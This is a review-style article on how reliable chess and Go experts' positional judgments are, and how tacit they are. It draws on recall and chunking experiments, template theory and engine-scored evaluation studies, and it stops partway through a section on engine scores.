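# The reliability and tacit character of expert positional judgment in chess and Go

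## What positional judgment is, and three questions to ask of it

In chess and Go, a positional judgment is an assessment, not based on a calculated forced line, of who stands better or which strategic features a position has. Strong players make such judgments within seconds and rely on them to choose moves, annotate games and teach. Psychologists have studied the skill since the 1940s, mostly in chess. Programmers have tried to imitate it, and researchers now use experts' judgments to find out what game-playing neural networks have learned.

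### Two games that nobody can calculate to the end

Chess is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. Each side starts with sixteen pieces of six kinds, which move in different ways, and a piece captures an enemy piece by moving onto its square. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot legally stop. Many games end in a draw because neither side can force checkmate. Pawns, the weakest pieces, move only forward, so a player's pawn formation changes slowly.

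In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a grid. Stones do not move, but a player removes enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to them. The player who has surrounded more territory at the end wins. White's score includes a bonus of several points, called komi, for moving second.

Chess and Go involve no dice or hidden cards. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) concluded from this that in every chess position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. This proves that every position has a definite result, but gives no practical way to find it. Assuming about thirty legal moves at each turn and games of forty moves a side, Shannon estimated that there are some 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine checking one line every microsecond would need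 more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Go is even harder to search exhaustively because it has a larger board and more legal moves.

Some claims about a position can be checked. If a player says White has mate in three, anyone can write down White's first move, every legal reply, White's answer to each, and so on to White's third move. The list is finite, and one defence that prevents mate by that move refutes the claim. Players call such claims tactical.

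A positional claim comes with no such list. A common example is "White has a small advantage", yet perfect play can end only in a win, a draw or a loss. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* notes that a program that saw every line to its end would need only the values −1, 0 and 1. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who survey the pieces for a moment, then either agree to a draw or see one of them resign. A small advantage makes sense only for players who make mistakes. It means that White will win from this position more often than Black when the two players are equally strong.

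Players still need positional judgment when they calculate. Shannon observed that they follow a few variations until the exchanges are over and the position is quiet, and then evaluate what they have reached. Almost every line that stops short of a forced result therefore ends in a judgment.

Other positional claims name a feature. A bishop moves diagonally, so it always stays on one colour, and its own pawns get in its way if they stand on that colour. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Bad Bishop* defines a bad bishop as one whose own pawns restrict its mobility. It adds that the bishop is less of a liability outside the pawn chain, and that some programs, including Crafty, count a bishop as bad only if its forward movement suffers. The same bishop can therefore be bad in one program and acceptable in another, and the rules of chess do not settle which is right.

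Go players call a group of stones thick when it is so well connected and so safe that it exerts power over the empty board around it. The rules do not mention thickness. To analyse problems about the opening (*fuseki* in Japanese) in *Observable Definitions of Fuseki Concepts*, Sanechika, Tajima and Müller first had to define thickness and three other everyday notions: the weak group, the "big place", and the *moyo*, a loose framework that may become territory. Boidhre, a Go forum user who makes no claim to strength, raised a fair objection to any such definition. Players may well agree on several conditions that every thick group meets, and then find that groups nobody would call thick meet them too.

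### How players record a verdict

Chess has a standard seven-step scale for judging who stands better, and books and databases print the steps as symbols. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, used the scale to collect verdicts from 63 strong players and converted the symbols to whole numbers.

| Symbol | Verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| +− | White has a decisive advantage | +3 |
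| ± | White has a clear advantage | +2 |
| ⩲ | White has a small advantage | +1 |
| = | The position is equal | 0 |
| ⩱ | Black has a small advantage | −1 |
| ∓ | Black has a clear advantage | −2 |
| −+ | Black has a decisive advantage | −3 |

No rule fixes the point at which a small advantage becomes a clear one. Players pick up the boundaries by reading annotated games.

Go players instead add up the territory each side has more or less secured, add an estimate for frameworks and the influence of thick groups, and subtract one for weak groups that will need defending. Suppose White has 55 secure points, Black has 48 and a large framework, and komi is 6.5. Black is ahead if the framework will yield at least 14 points, and the positional judgment lies in estimating whether it will.

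### Ratings, engines and tablebases

Studies of expert judgment need a measure of expertise. In chess this is the Elo rating, which is calculated from a player's results. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. Chassy and colleagues grouped their players in the usual way, with candidate masters from 2000, masters from 2200, international players from 2400 and world-class players from 2600. In Go, amateurs rise through the *kyu* grades to first dan and beyond, and a difference of one grade is worth roughly one extra stone at the start of the game. Professionals have a separate scale from first to ninth dan, and a professional first dan is far stronger than an amateur first dan.

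An engine is a program that plays the game. It searches many lines ahead and gives the current position a number, called the engine evaluation. Chess engines used to measure this in pawns, so 1.00 meant a lead of one pawn. In Stockfish, a leading chess engine, 1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning and 0.00 means an almost certain draw, according to its documentation. Its developers fitted this conversion to games that Stockfish played against itself, with a minute per side and a fraction of a second added for each move. The evaluation is thus a forecast of the result between two players far stronger than any human, and a position at 0.00 may still be very hard for a person to defend. Go engines give a probability of winning, and some add an expected margin in points.

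Chess positions with few pieces have exact answers, which can be found by working backward from the end, a principle Shannon described. The computer first marks every checkmate, then every position from which a player can move into one, then every position in which each legal move hands the opponent a win, and so on until it finds no new positions to mark. The whole game is far too large for this, since Shannon put the number of possible positions at roughly 10⁴³, but programmers have completed the tables, called tablebases, for all positions with seven pieces or fewer. When Stockfish's search reaches a tablebase win, it reports a score near 200, which is a code for a proved result rather than an estimated lead of 200 pawns.

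### Accuracy, reliability and statability

People who call a master's judgment good may mean any of three things. They may mean that it is accurate, or close to the correct answer. Outside the positions solved by tablebases, nobody knows the correct answer, so researchers use an engine's evaluation instead. Chassy and colleagues, for example, counted the steps between the player's verdict and the engine's evaluation. They may mean that the judgment is reliable, so that another master, or the same master next month, would give the same verdict. The usual statistic for this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two judges would reach by chance. Or they may mean that the master can explain the judgment fully enough for someone else to reach the same verdict by following the explanation.

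An invented example shows how much these can differ. Three players judge the same five positions on the seven-step scale, then again a month later.

| Position | Engine | Anna, both times | Bruno, both times | Clara, first time | Clara, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | +2 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

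Anna is accurate and reliable, but when someone asks for her reasons, she can only say that one side's pieces look comfortable. Bruno uses a written formula that anybody could apply, and he consistently overrates White by one step. Clara also has a written formula, based on counting each side's legal moves, but she counts hastily and makes errors in both directions. Her two verdicts on each position differ by two steps, but their average matches the engine's exactly.

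Bruno and Clara each have an error of one step on a single verdict, so a study that measured only error would rate them equal. But subtracting one step corrects all of Bruno's verdicts, whereas correcting Clara's takes more sittings.

Judges who are all exactly right must agree, so disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because players who learned from the same books and teachers can share the same mistake.

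### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, developed the modern form of the idea that people can know things they cannot state. As he put it in *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he distinguished two ways of being aware of something, attending to it and relying on it. A cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular movements. Someone who recognises a face relies on its features in the same way, and can pick it out among a million but usually cannot tell how. What a person knows only by relying on it is tacit. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) describes tacit knowledge as actual knowledge whose content "cannot be explicitly stated".

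Polanyi also had experimental support. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when questioned.

Polanyi thought that people with tacit knowledge can still explain what they do, though their explanations may be wrong. He wrote that a cyclist may have "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea" of how cycling works and still ride perfectly well. A chess or Go master's fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the judgment rests on the reasons given. Polanyi also thought that tacit knowing itself can be mistaken, and he counted optical illusions as examples. A master who says "I just feel that White is better" has shown only that the judgment is hard to put into words, and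 it may still be wrong.

Polanyi granted that analysis can put some of this knowledge into words, but thought that the words are seldom enough by themselves. A correct formula for balancing a bicycle relates the curve to the speed and the angle of lean, but nobody learns to ride by memorising it. Chess manuals have a similar limitation. Chassy and colleagues list the criteria that manuals recommend: king safety, material, piece activity, pawn structure, space, control of the centre and initiative. The manuals rarely explain how to combine them, for instance whether extra space makes up for an exposed king, and very strong players seldom go through the list anyway. Psychologists try to explain these players' judgment through chunks and templates, which are familiar configurations that a player has stored in memory.

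Shannon's illustrative formula for combining the criteria gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the opponent's total. Shannon called the formula crude. He warned that the maxims behind it have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that some positions probably contradict each of them. A formula like this can be stated in full because it leaves out most of what a master sees.

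### Why researchers on neural networks need the answers

A neural network that plays chess converts each position into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes a move from them. To test whether the activations represent a strategic concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which researchers look for a direction in activation space along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it.

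Somebody first has to sort the positions into those two groups, and a strong player is the obvious choice. Lomasov and colleagues took some of their positions from an existing test suite of 1,500 that experts had sorted by theme. For the rest, they had players rated above 2200 annotate 240 new positions, forty for each of six concepts such as centre control and knight outposts. If such labels are inaccurate or unreliable, a probe can fail even though the network has the concept. If the experts cannot explain how they chose the labels, nobody else can check them or extend them to new positions.

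Researchers can avoid relying on experts by taking the concepts from a program. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows earlier work by McGrath and colleagues in using the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. These terms label a position the same way every time, and anyone can read the rules that produce the labels. But the rules may not pick out the positions that a strong player would, and programmers do not even agree on a rule for the bad bishop.

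## Experiments on what experts see and remember

A master seems to take in the whole board at once, while a programmer's rule for the bad bishop covers a few squares at a time. To study how masters do this, psychologists show a player a position for a few seconds, cover it, and ask the player to rebuild it from memory. The test does not depend on the player's explanations, and it led to the main theory of how strong players judge positions so quickly.

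### Five seconds with a chess position

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot recorded players thinking aloud in the 1940s and found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players. Masters did clearly better on a memory test. De Groot took positions from recent grandmaster games that the players did not know, avoided any with an exchange in progress, and showed each for five seconds or less. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares. The number dropped sharply below master level.

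Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (rated roughly 1800 to 2000) and a beginner. They used positions from about move 21 and about move 41 of real games, and made random boards by scattering the pieces of a real position. The table gives the average number of pieces each player replaced correctly after one five-second look. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, estimated the random-board figures from the published graph.

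| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24–26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Endgame, 12–15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Middle game, pieces scattered at random | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master's advantage in recall disappeared on random boards, so a good general memory cannot explain it. Memory of particular games cannot explain it either, because in a further test the master recognised four of nine positions within a second but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% of pieces against 79%).

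The master recalled 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 that de Groot's players recalled. Some of the positions came from games between weaker players, and others were taken from the middle of an exchange. The master complained that certain positions looked "unreasonable". When Chase and Simon switched to quiet positions from master games, the master's score rose from 62% to 81%. So even among real positions, a master remembers typical ones much better.

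Chess experts keep a small advantage on random positions, although textbooks went on to teach that they lose it entirely. Gobet and Simon reviewed 13 experiments that showed players random boards for three to ten seconds, and the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the chance of 12 or more such results would be about 0.0017. The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five on positions from games, and most of the experiments had too few players to detect it. Masters put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did, so they were not simply guessing more. Gobet and Simon suggest that a random board contains a few familiar groups of pieces by accident, and that masters find more of them because they know more groups. Their computer simulation also recalled more of a random board as it learned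 more patterns from real games.

### Finding chunks in the pauses

Short-term memory holds only about seven items, yet a master can put more than 20 pieces back on the board from memory. Chase and Simon inferred that masters store pieces in familiar groups, or chunks, and keep only a label for each group in short-term memory. If short-term memory had room for about five labels, each chunk would need to contain four or five pieces. Players perceive the groups too quickly to describe them, so Chase and Simon needed another way to find the boundaries between chunks.

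Chase and Simon first filmed players copying a position that stayed in view. A player would glance at it, place a few pieces, and glance again. Pieces placed after a single glance nearly always followed each other within two seconds. When the player looked back at the position between two placements, the gap averaged about three seconds. Chase and Simon then applied the two-second limit to recall, treating any longer pause as a boundary between chunks.

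To check that the boundaries were real, they recorded whether each pair of pieces placed in succession was related by attack, defence, adjacency, shared colour or shared type. Pairs with none of these relations made up 32% of all possible pairs on the boards, but only 3% of the pairs placed within two seconds of each other and 26% of those placed with a longer pause between them. Pieces placed in quick succession were therefore usually related, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related only slightly more often than chance would predict.

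The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. Chase and Simon had expected all three to recall about the same number of chunks, but the master averaged 7.7, the Class A player 5.7 and the beginner 5.3. They suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or might fill in part of the board from knowledge of where pieces usually stand. Filling in could account for much of the recall, since de Groot had pointed out that a person can get more than 44% of the pieces right by setting up an average master position.

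In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) tested 25 rated players and 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. Instead of identifying chunks by timing pauses, they counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them consecutively on two separate attempts. Players and non-players differed in almost every property of their chunks, and stronger players' largest chunks tended to be bigger.

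The two methods do not always find the same chunks. One participant placed the same six pieces together on both attempts, which makes them one chunk. But the participant had paused before placing a rook and a king, so the two-second rule split the six pieces into three chunks, the largest with four. The evidence that players remember pieces in groups is strong, but where a group begins and ends depends partly on the method used to identify it.

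### Templates and the CHREST program

The psychologist Dennis Holding collected about forty findings against the chunking theory. Gobet and Simon accepted two of the criticisms in their reply, *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998). According to the theory, storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds, but players remember a briefly shown position almost as well after an interruption, so they must store it faster. The theory's chunks, which had at most six or seven pieces, were also too small to explain a master's grasp of a whole position.

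The chunks were small partly because Chase and Simon's players picked up real pieces, and a hand can hold only a few. When Gobet and Simon had masters and grandmasters place pieces on a computer screen, chunks reached 17 pieces on average. Gobet and Clarkson also found that masters placed chunks of up to 15 pieces and held fewer chunks at once than the original theory predicted.

Gobet and Simon's revision, template theory, holds that chunks a player often meets grow into templates. A template has a fixed core and slots for details that vary. In a familiar opening, for example, the core may be the castled king and most of the pawns, which stand on the same squares in every game, while a slot holds the position of one of the bishops. Filling a slot takes much less time than learning a new chunk.

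CHREST is a computer program that puts the theory to work. Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly (2015), in *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures*, argue that such programs are necessary because a theory stated only in words leaves its mechanisms vague. CHREST simulates a brief look at a position as follows:

1. A simulated eye lands on a square and picks up the pieces on and around it.
2. The program sorts these pieces through a branching network of tests, which it has built up from earlier positions, until it reaches the stored chunk that fits best.
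3. It places a pointer to that chunk in a short-term memory with room for only a few pointers.
4. If the chunk has grown into a template, the program fills the slots with other pieces it has seen.
5. The eye moves to another square and the cycle repeats until time runs out. The program then rebuilds the board from what its pointers lead to.

The theory also explains how players choose moves. A player may have linked a chunk or template to a move that is often good in such positions, to a plan, or to a judgment about who stands better. A master who recognises an isolated pawn, for instance, may think at once of putting a knight on the square in front of it. The player then imagines the position after that move and recognises patterns in it that suggest further moves.

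There is less evidence that recognised patterns trigger moves than there is for the theory's account of recall. Gobet and Simon cite Pertti Saariluoma's finding that players tend to choose a familiar mating pattern even when an unfamiliar mate is shorter. This fits the theory, and it also shows that a recognised pattern can lead a strong player away from the best move.

### Choosing moves on random boards

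In 1982, Holding and Reynolds tested whether chess skill consists only of recognising patterns on the board, in which case it should disappear in positions without them. They showed partly random positions for a few seconds to players from novice to expert strength. The stronger players recalled these positions no better than the weaker ones, but searched them more effectively for the best move. Holding concluded that skill lies mainly in searching ahead and evaluating, helped by general knowledge that players do not store as chunks.

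Gobet and Simon replied that players use patterns at every step of their analysis, not only at the start. A few sensible moves may turn a chaotic position into one with familiar features, and a memory test on the original position cannot detect this. The reply is fair, so the experiment does not refute the theory, but it does not support it either, because Holding and Reynolds did not measure recall of the positions that players reached in their analysis. A study of this size could also easily miss a difference in recall of one piece per 400 rating points.

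Few psychologists now treat recognition and search as rivals. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated de Groot's think-aloud study with 48 players, found some results that favoured each account, and proposed combining them. A master's positional judgment could therefore come from a stored pattern or a short calculation, and we cannot tell which from the judgment alone.

### Overlapping groups in Go

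Reitman (1976), in *Skilled perception in Go*, applied the pause method to a Go master and a Go beginner, but no single pause length divided either player's recall into consistent chunks. According to Burmeister, Saito and colleagues in *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, Reitman's explanation was that the Go groups overlapped, whereas chess chunks can be listed one after another or nested inside larger ones. The pause method assumes that each piece belongs to one chunk, but a single Go stone can help defend one group while it threatens another. Anyone who asks a master whether a group is thick therefore has to settle which stones belong to it, and the master may not see a single answer.

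Burmeister and colleagues gave strong Go players two tasks with the openings of professional games. In one, stones appeared on a screen one at a time and the player then replayed them in order. In the other, the player saw only the first stone and had to guess where each later one went, and the computer marked each attempt right or wrong. An 8-dan amateur recalled the sequences almost perfectly with two seconds between stones. With half a second between stones, this player did about as well as experienced players did with two seconds. In the guessing task, the display sometimes lagged, and the same player kept placing stones without feedback, nearly all of them correctly.

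The player reported making up a story as the stones appeared and remembering moves because they fit the story. One move surprised the player, who misplaced the preceding move when replaying the sequence. Another strong player reported remembering what the two opponents had been thinking. These reports suggest that Go masters remember a stone's purpose along with its position. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from three players, all recalling openings, which often follow standard corner sequences.

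### Sorting positions by likeness

Strategic concepts are useful because they apply to positions that look different from each other. In *Understanding Our Understanding of Strategic Scenarios*, Linhares and Brum (2007) asked chess players to pair up positions. The players saw strong similarities between very different positions if the pieces had the same abstract roles in both. For example, a rook that ties a knight to the defence of its king has the same role as a bishop that ties down a rook on the other side of the board. They took this as evidence against the view that chunks mainly record particular pieces on particular squares.

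Linhares and Brum (2007) asked chess players to pair similar positions and told them to look for abstract similarity. Bilalić and Gobet (2009), in *They do what they are told to do*, repeated the experiment with varied instructions. Experts paired positions by abstract similarity when asked to, and by concrete similarity when asked for that instead. Bilalić and Gobet concluded that the task cannot show how experts perceive positions.

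According to Gong and colleagues, Linhares and Brum answered that experts, unlike novices, could encode positions abstractly. Lane and Gobet's *Perception in Chess and Beyond* later continued the argument over whether expert perception rests on surface similarity or on analogy. The chess psychologist Neil Charness suggested that skilled players can represent a position in many ways and choose among them to suit the task.

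Linhares and Brum's answer is good as far as ability goes, since an instruction cannot make a novice see a likeness that the novice does not understand. But it does not show what experts notice without being told what to look for. Concept labels have the same limitation. When Lomasov and colleagues had strong players label positions, the name of the concept was itself an instruction. The labels show that the players can apply the concept on request, but not that they think in those terms during a game. Small changes in wording may also matter, since the same master could easily give different labels when asked to "mark the bishops blocked by their own pawns" and to "mark the bad bishops."

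### Relations that players register without awareness

Some of what experts perceive never reaches awareness. *Playing chess unconsciously* (2009) describes an experiment in which players judged whether a small board showed a king in check. Before each board the researchers flashed another one, masked so that the players did not consciously see it. Experts, but not novices, answered faster when both boards called for the same answer. Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2024), in *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, report that the experiment tested 12 chess players and 24 novices. They also describe an experiment in which players had to attend to one attacking piece and ignore another. The experts could not help reacting to the piece they were supposed to ignore, while the novices ignored it easily.

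Experts' advantage depends on familiar shapes. Reingold and Sheridan showed players six small boards at once and asked them to find the one with a double check, in which two pieces attack the king together. Experts were much faster when the boards showed the usual piece symbols. On other trials, letters stood for the pieces. Küchelmann and colleagues take the comparison to mean that the skill is mainly visual and depends less on step-by-step deduction.

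Eye movements suggest that experts also perceive more than isolated attacks. Gobet reports that during a five-second look at a position, masters' eyes land more often on the squares that matter, although the players say afterwards that they calculated very little. Küchelmann and colleagues review other studies in which experts looked at empty squares between pieces more often than weaker players did, as if taking in several pieces at once.

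A check is a simple case, however, because the rules define it and anyone can verify it. The experiments on checks do not test whether experts also register a thick group or a weak pawn without awareness.

### Specialists in an opening

If chunks come from experience, players should have more of them for positions that come up in their own games. Bilalić and colleagues tested this with players who specialise in particular openings. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, report that the specialists did about one standard deviation better on positions from their own openings than on positions from others, both in recall and in solving problems. A standard deviation is 200 rating points, so a grandmaster outside their specialism performs like a master.

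A rating reflects a player's average strength in the positions they usually reach. If a researcher hires a grandmaster to label positions from many openings, the labels will be grandmaster-level for the familiar positions and closer to master level for the rest, a difference the title alone doesn't show.

Knowledge of an opening can also take the place of judgment. Chassy and Gobet examined 76,562 games from 2008, recorded where a player first left the known sequences of moves, and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. Opening books evaluate the positions they cover, so a master who calls one of these positions slightly better for White may be remembering the book's evaluation.

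### Chunks and named concepts

Experts' labels would be better grounded if the patterns in a master's memory matched the concepts players name. Chase and Simon's master produced 77 chunks across 14 positions, and 60 fitted three types: pawn chains, castled kings, and clusters of pieces of one colour. Players have names for some of these formations, but Chase and Simon chose the categories themselves, and the categories describe how the pieces are arranged, not whether the arrangement is good for its owner.

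A strategic concept is also more general than a chunk. Gobet and Simon cite evidence that chunks record the squares on which pieces stand, so the same formation moved one column to the left counts as a different chunk. A bishop can be bad on dozens of squares and behind many different pawn formations. If the theory is right, "bad bishop" must correspond to a large family of chunks, and recall experiments cannot show which chunks belong to it. Chassy and Gobet class both chunks and templates as knowledge that is not open to conscious inspection, so masters cannot say which ones do either. A direct test would have masters both recall a set of positions and label them by concept, then check whether positions with the same label share chunks.

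## Experiments that score judgments against an engine

To test whether players judge positions correctly, researchers ask them which side stands better and compare the answers with a reference, which in recent studies is an engine. Recall experiments measure only how much of a position a player takes in.

### Two early studies

In 1979 the psychologist Dennis Holding gave players three minutes to evaluate each position, and the stronger players gave more correct evaluations. In 1981 Neil Charness asked players whether endgames were won, lost or drawn, and again the stronger players did better.

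Chassy and colleagues see two weaknesses in these experiments. The best players in both were Class A, so neither included anyone rated 2000 or higher. Chassy and colleagues also consider the time limits too long for a test of intuition. Three minutes is enough to calculate a good deal, and they object even to the ten seconds they report for Charness's experiment.

According to Hambrick's (1998) summary, Charness's paper divided answers into quick and slow at ten seconds. Stronger players gave quick answers no more often than weaker players, but more of their quick answers were right. Among the slow answers, rating made no difference to accuracy. Players decided for themselves when to answer, so each player's slow answers probably came from the positions that player found hardest. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that weaker players catch up when they take their time.

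### Five seconds and seven verdicts

Chassy and colleagues recruited much stronger players and allowed much less time. Their 63 participants ranged from candidate masters to a player rated above 2800. Eight were rated above 2700, when only 39 players in the world had reached that rating. The 56 positions came from recent tournament games between professionals rated about 2600 on average. The researchers avoided games by the very best players because analysts publish verdicts on those immediately, and the participants might have remembered them.

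The engine Fritz 12 supplied the reference verdicts. For each of the seven steps on the standard scale, the researchers chose four positions with few pieces (about 16) and four with many (about 25). Players saw a position for five seconds, then the screen went blank and they picked one of the seven verdicts. Most answers came within another two and a half seconds. The error was the number of steps between the player's verdict and Fritz's.

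Someone who answered "equal" every time, without looking at the board, would be off by about 1.71 steps on average. The seven verdicts were equally common, so this person would be off by 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps equally often, which averages 12/7. The last column of the table shows how far each group improved on this baseline.

| Group | Players | Mean error (steps) | Improvement on always answering "equal" |
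|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters (2000–2199) | 14 | 1.58 | 8% |
| Masters (2200–2399) | 15 | 1.52 | 11% |
| International players (2400–2599) | 17 | 1.39 | 19% |
| World-class players (2600 and above) | 17 | 1.17 | 32% |

After five seconds, a candidate master's judgment of a position is barely closer to the engine's than the same answer for every position would be. Even the best players in the world are off by more than one step on average, where one step is, for example, the difference between a clear advantage and a small one.

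Candidate masters may still see something useful in five seconds. A player who picks the right side in three out of four unequal positions but always answers "clear advantage", even when the position is equal, would have an average error of 11/7, or about 1.57, almost exactly the candidate masters' figure. Bold verdicts can produce large errors on this measure, so a player can have a good idea of who stands better and still score little better than someone who never commits to a side. Chassy and colleagues analysed only the size of the errors, so their results do not show how often players picked the right side or whether some consistently overrated one colour.

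Rating accounted for 44% of the variance in error. The fitted line was

error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × Elo

so 100 rating points reduce the error by about 0.07 steps. The line reaches zero at a rating of 4366, far beyond any human. At the other end it reaches 1.71, the error of the constant answer, at a rating of about 1990. If it holds below the range of the study, the Class A players whom Holding and Charness tested would have gained nothing from a five-second look, at least by this measure.

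The 44% refers to differences between players' averages over 56 verdicts, and averaging removes much of the luck in single verdicts. Chassy and colleagues also sorted the verdicts by response time, which left fewer in each average. Rating then explained only 15% to 19% of the variance for answers given within four seconds, and almost none for answers that took four to five seconds. A player's rating is therefore a fairly good guide to their average accuracy but a poor guide to whether a single verdict is right.

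Players made larger errors when one side had a decisive advantage than when the position was close to equal. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts know less about extreme positions because they meet them less often. A simpler explanation is that the ends of the scale leave more room for error. Random guesses would miss by 3 steps on average in decisive positions and by 1.7 in equal ones. Players who prefer moderate judgments would also produce this pattern.

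### What more time might add

Strong players normally spend far longer than five seconds on a difficult position. De Groot's players took about three minutes on average to get their bearings before they proposed moves, and the players in Gobet's later version of the study took a little over two. The errors in the table therefore measure first impressions, not the accuracy of a grandmaster's verdict after ten minutes of study.

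Several experiments disagree about how much extra time improves the choice of a move. Calderwood and colleagues found that masters played about as well at five seconds a move as at two minutes, while weaker club players got worse. According to *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, a top grandmaster played only slightly below the usual standard against half a dozen grandmasters at once, with little time to look ahead in any game. But Chang and Lane found that stronger players search more than weaker ones even in games of five minutes a side, and sometimes spend more than a minute and a half on a single move, which suggests that the extra thinking helps.

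None of these experiments asked players for a verdict on the whole position. Extra time is unlikely to make verdicts worse, so the average error of world-class players who can think at leisure is probably at most 1.17 steps, though we don't know how much lower it would be. Calderwood's results suggest that hurrying hurts masters less than weaker players. If so, weaker players should gain more from extra time, and a five-second test would exaggerate the gap between the groups.

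### Does a master see the whole position at once?

Chassy and colleagues also used their results to compare two theories of intuition. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that experts grasp a situation as a whole, without ever breaking it into parts. Chassy and colleagues take this to predict that the number of pieces makes no difference to the quality of five-second judgments. In template theory, players recognise one chunk after another, which takes longer when there are more pieces, so the theory predicts worse judgments on crowded boards.

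Players' average error was 1.31 steps on boards with about 16 pieces and 1.50 on boards with about 25. Each set contained the seven verdicts in equal numbers, so always answering "equal" would have given an average error of 1.71 on either. The result favours template theory only moderately, because crowded boards may be harder for other reasons. They offer more legal moves (40 on average, against 29), and their outcomes may depend more on calculation, which nobody can do in five seconds. A lead of one piece is also easier to notice among 16 pieces than among 25. The result is also compatible with holistic perception, if experts see the whole board at once but less accurately when it is complicated. To separate the theories, researchers would need to vary the viewing time. If players build up their picture piece by piece, a few more seconds should help more on crowded boards.

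### Scoring the move instead of the verdict

Many researchers score the move a player chooses, because a move is easier to collect than a judgment of the position and players choose moves in every game. Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes per position and asked them to think aloud. The quality of the first move a player mentioned accounted for 7.8% of the variance in skill, and the quality of the move finally chosen accounted for 15.2%. In complex positions, players of all strengths improved on their first idea by thinking longer.

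Chassy and colleagues contrast the 15% with their own 44% and argue that a verdict measures intuition better. They admit that other differences may have contributed. Their test had more positions, which makes each player's average steadier, and their players covered a wide range at the top of the rating scale. In Gobet's 1998 study, the quality of the chosen move accounted for 29%, so the figure varies a good deal even among studies that score moves.

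Their other argument is more convincing. A player can often find the right move by looking at only part of the board, but must weigh the whole position to judge who stands better. For example, a piece under attack may have only one safe square. A player may also correctly see that White is better and then choose a poor move, because several moves look natural and only one keeps the advantage. Studies of move choice therefore measure something narrower than positional judgment.

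Some of these experiments test whether players do better by considering more moves. According to the Take-the-First heuristic, experienced people should generally choose the first option that comes to mind, because experience brings up good options first. Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues tested this on 34 chess players in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022). The first move players thought of was on average better than the second, and the second better than the third. Weaker players did worse in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially when short of time.

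Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players, most of them weaker than those in the original. Each player saw two tactical and two strategic positions, and had 15 seconds to pick a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives and four minutes to calculate and settle on a final choice. This time the first move was not significantly better than the later ones. Raab and colleagues had expected stronger players to list fewer moves, but in most comparisons a higher rating went with a longer list. This does not show that listing more moves helps, since strong players may know more good moves. The results do suggest that the advice to trust one's first idea applies only to very strong players.

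The same study shows that results can depend heavily on the reference. Raab and colleagues scored every move twice, once with human experts' ratings from the original study and once with Stockfish. The 15-second choices were much better in the strategic positions than in the tactical ones by Stockfish's scores, but the experts' ratings showed no significant difference. In one strategic position, Stockfish scored two pawn moves equally at 0, while the experts gave one 2 points and the other 4, on a scale where the best move got 5. The experts also gave 3 points to a bishop move that Stockfish scored almost a pawn lower than either pawn move. The human ratings could be wrong, but researchers who rely on an engine should check what its scores mean.

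### Why engine scores change with depth

Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, argued that positions have no true value in pawns, such as +0.40. Players often assume that they do, and that an engine gets closer to this value by searching deeper. An engine needs finer numbers than win, draw and loss because it has to make progress towards a win as well as preserve it.

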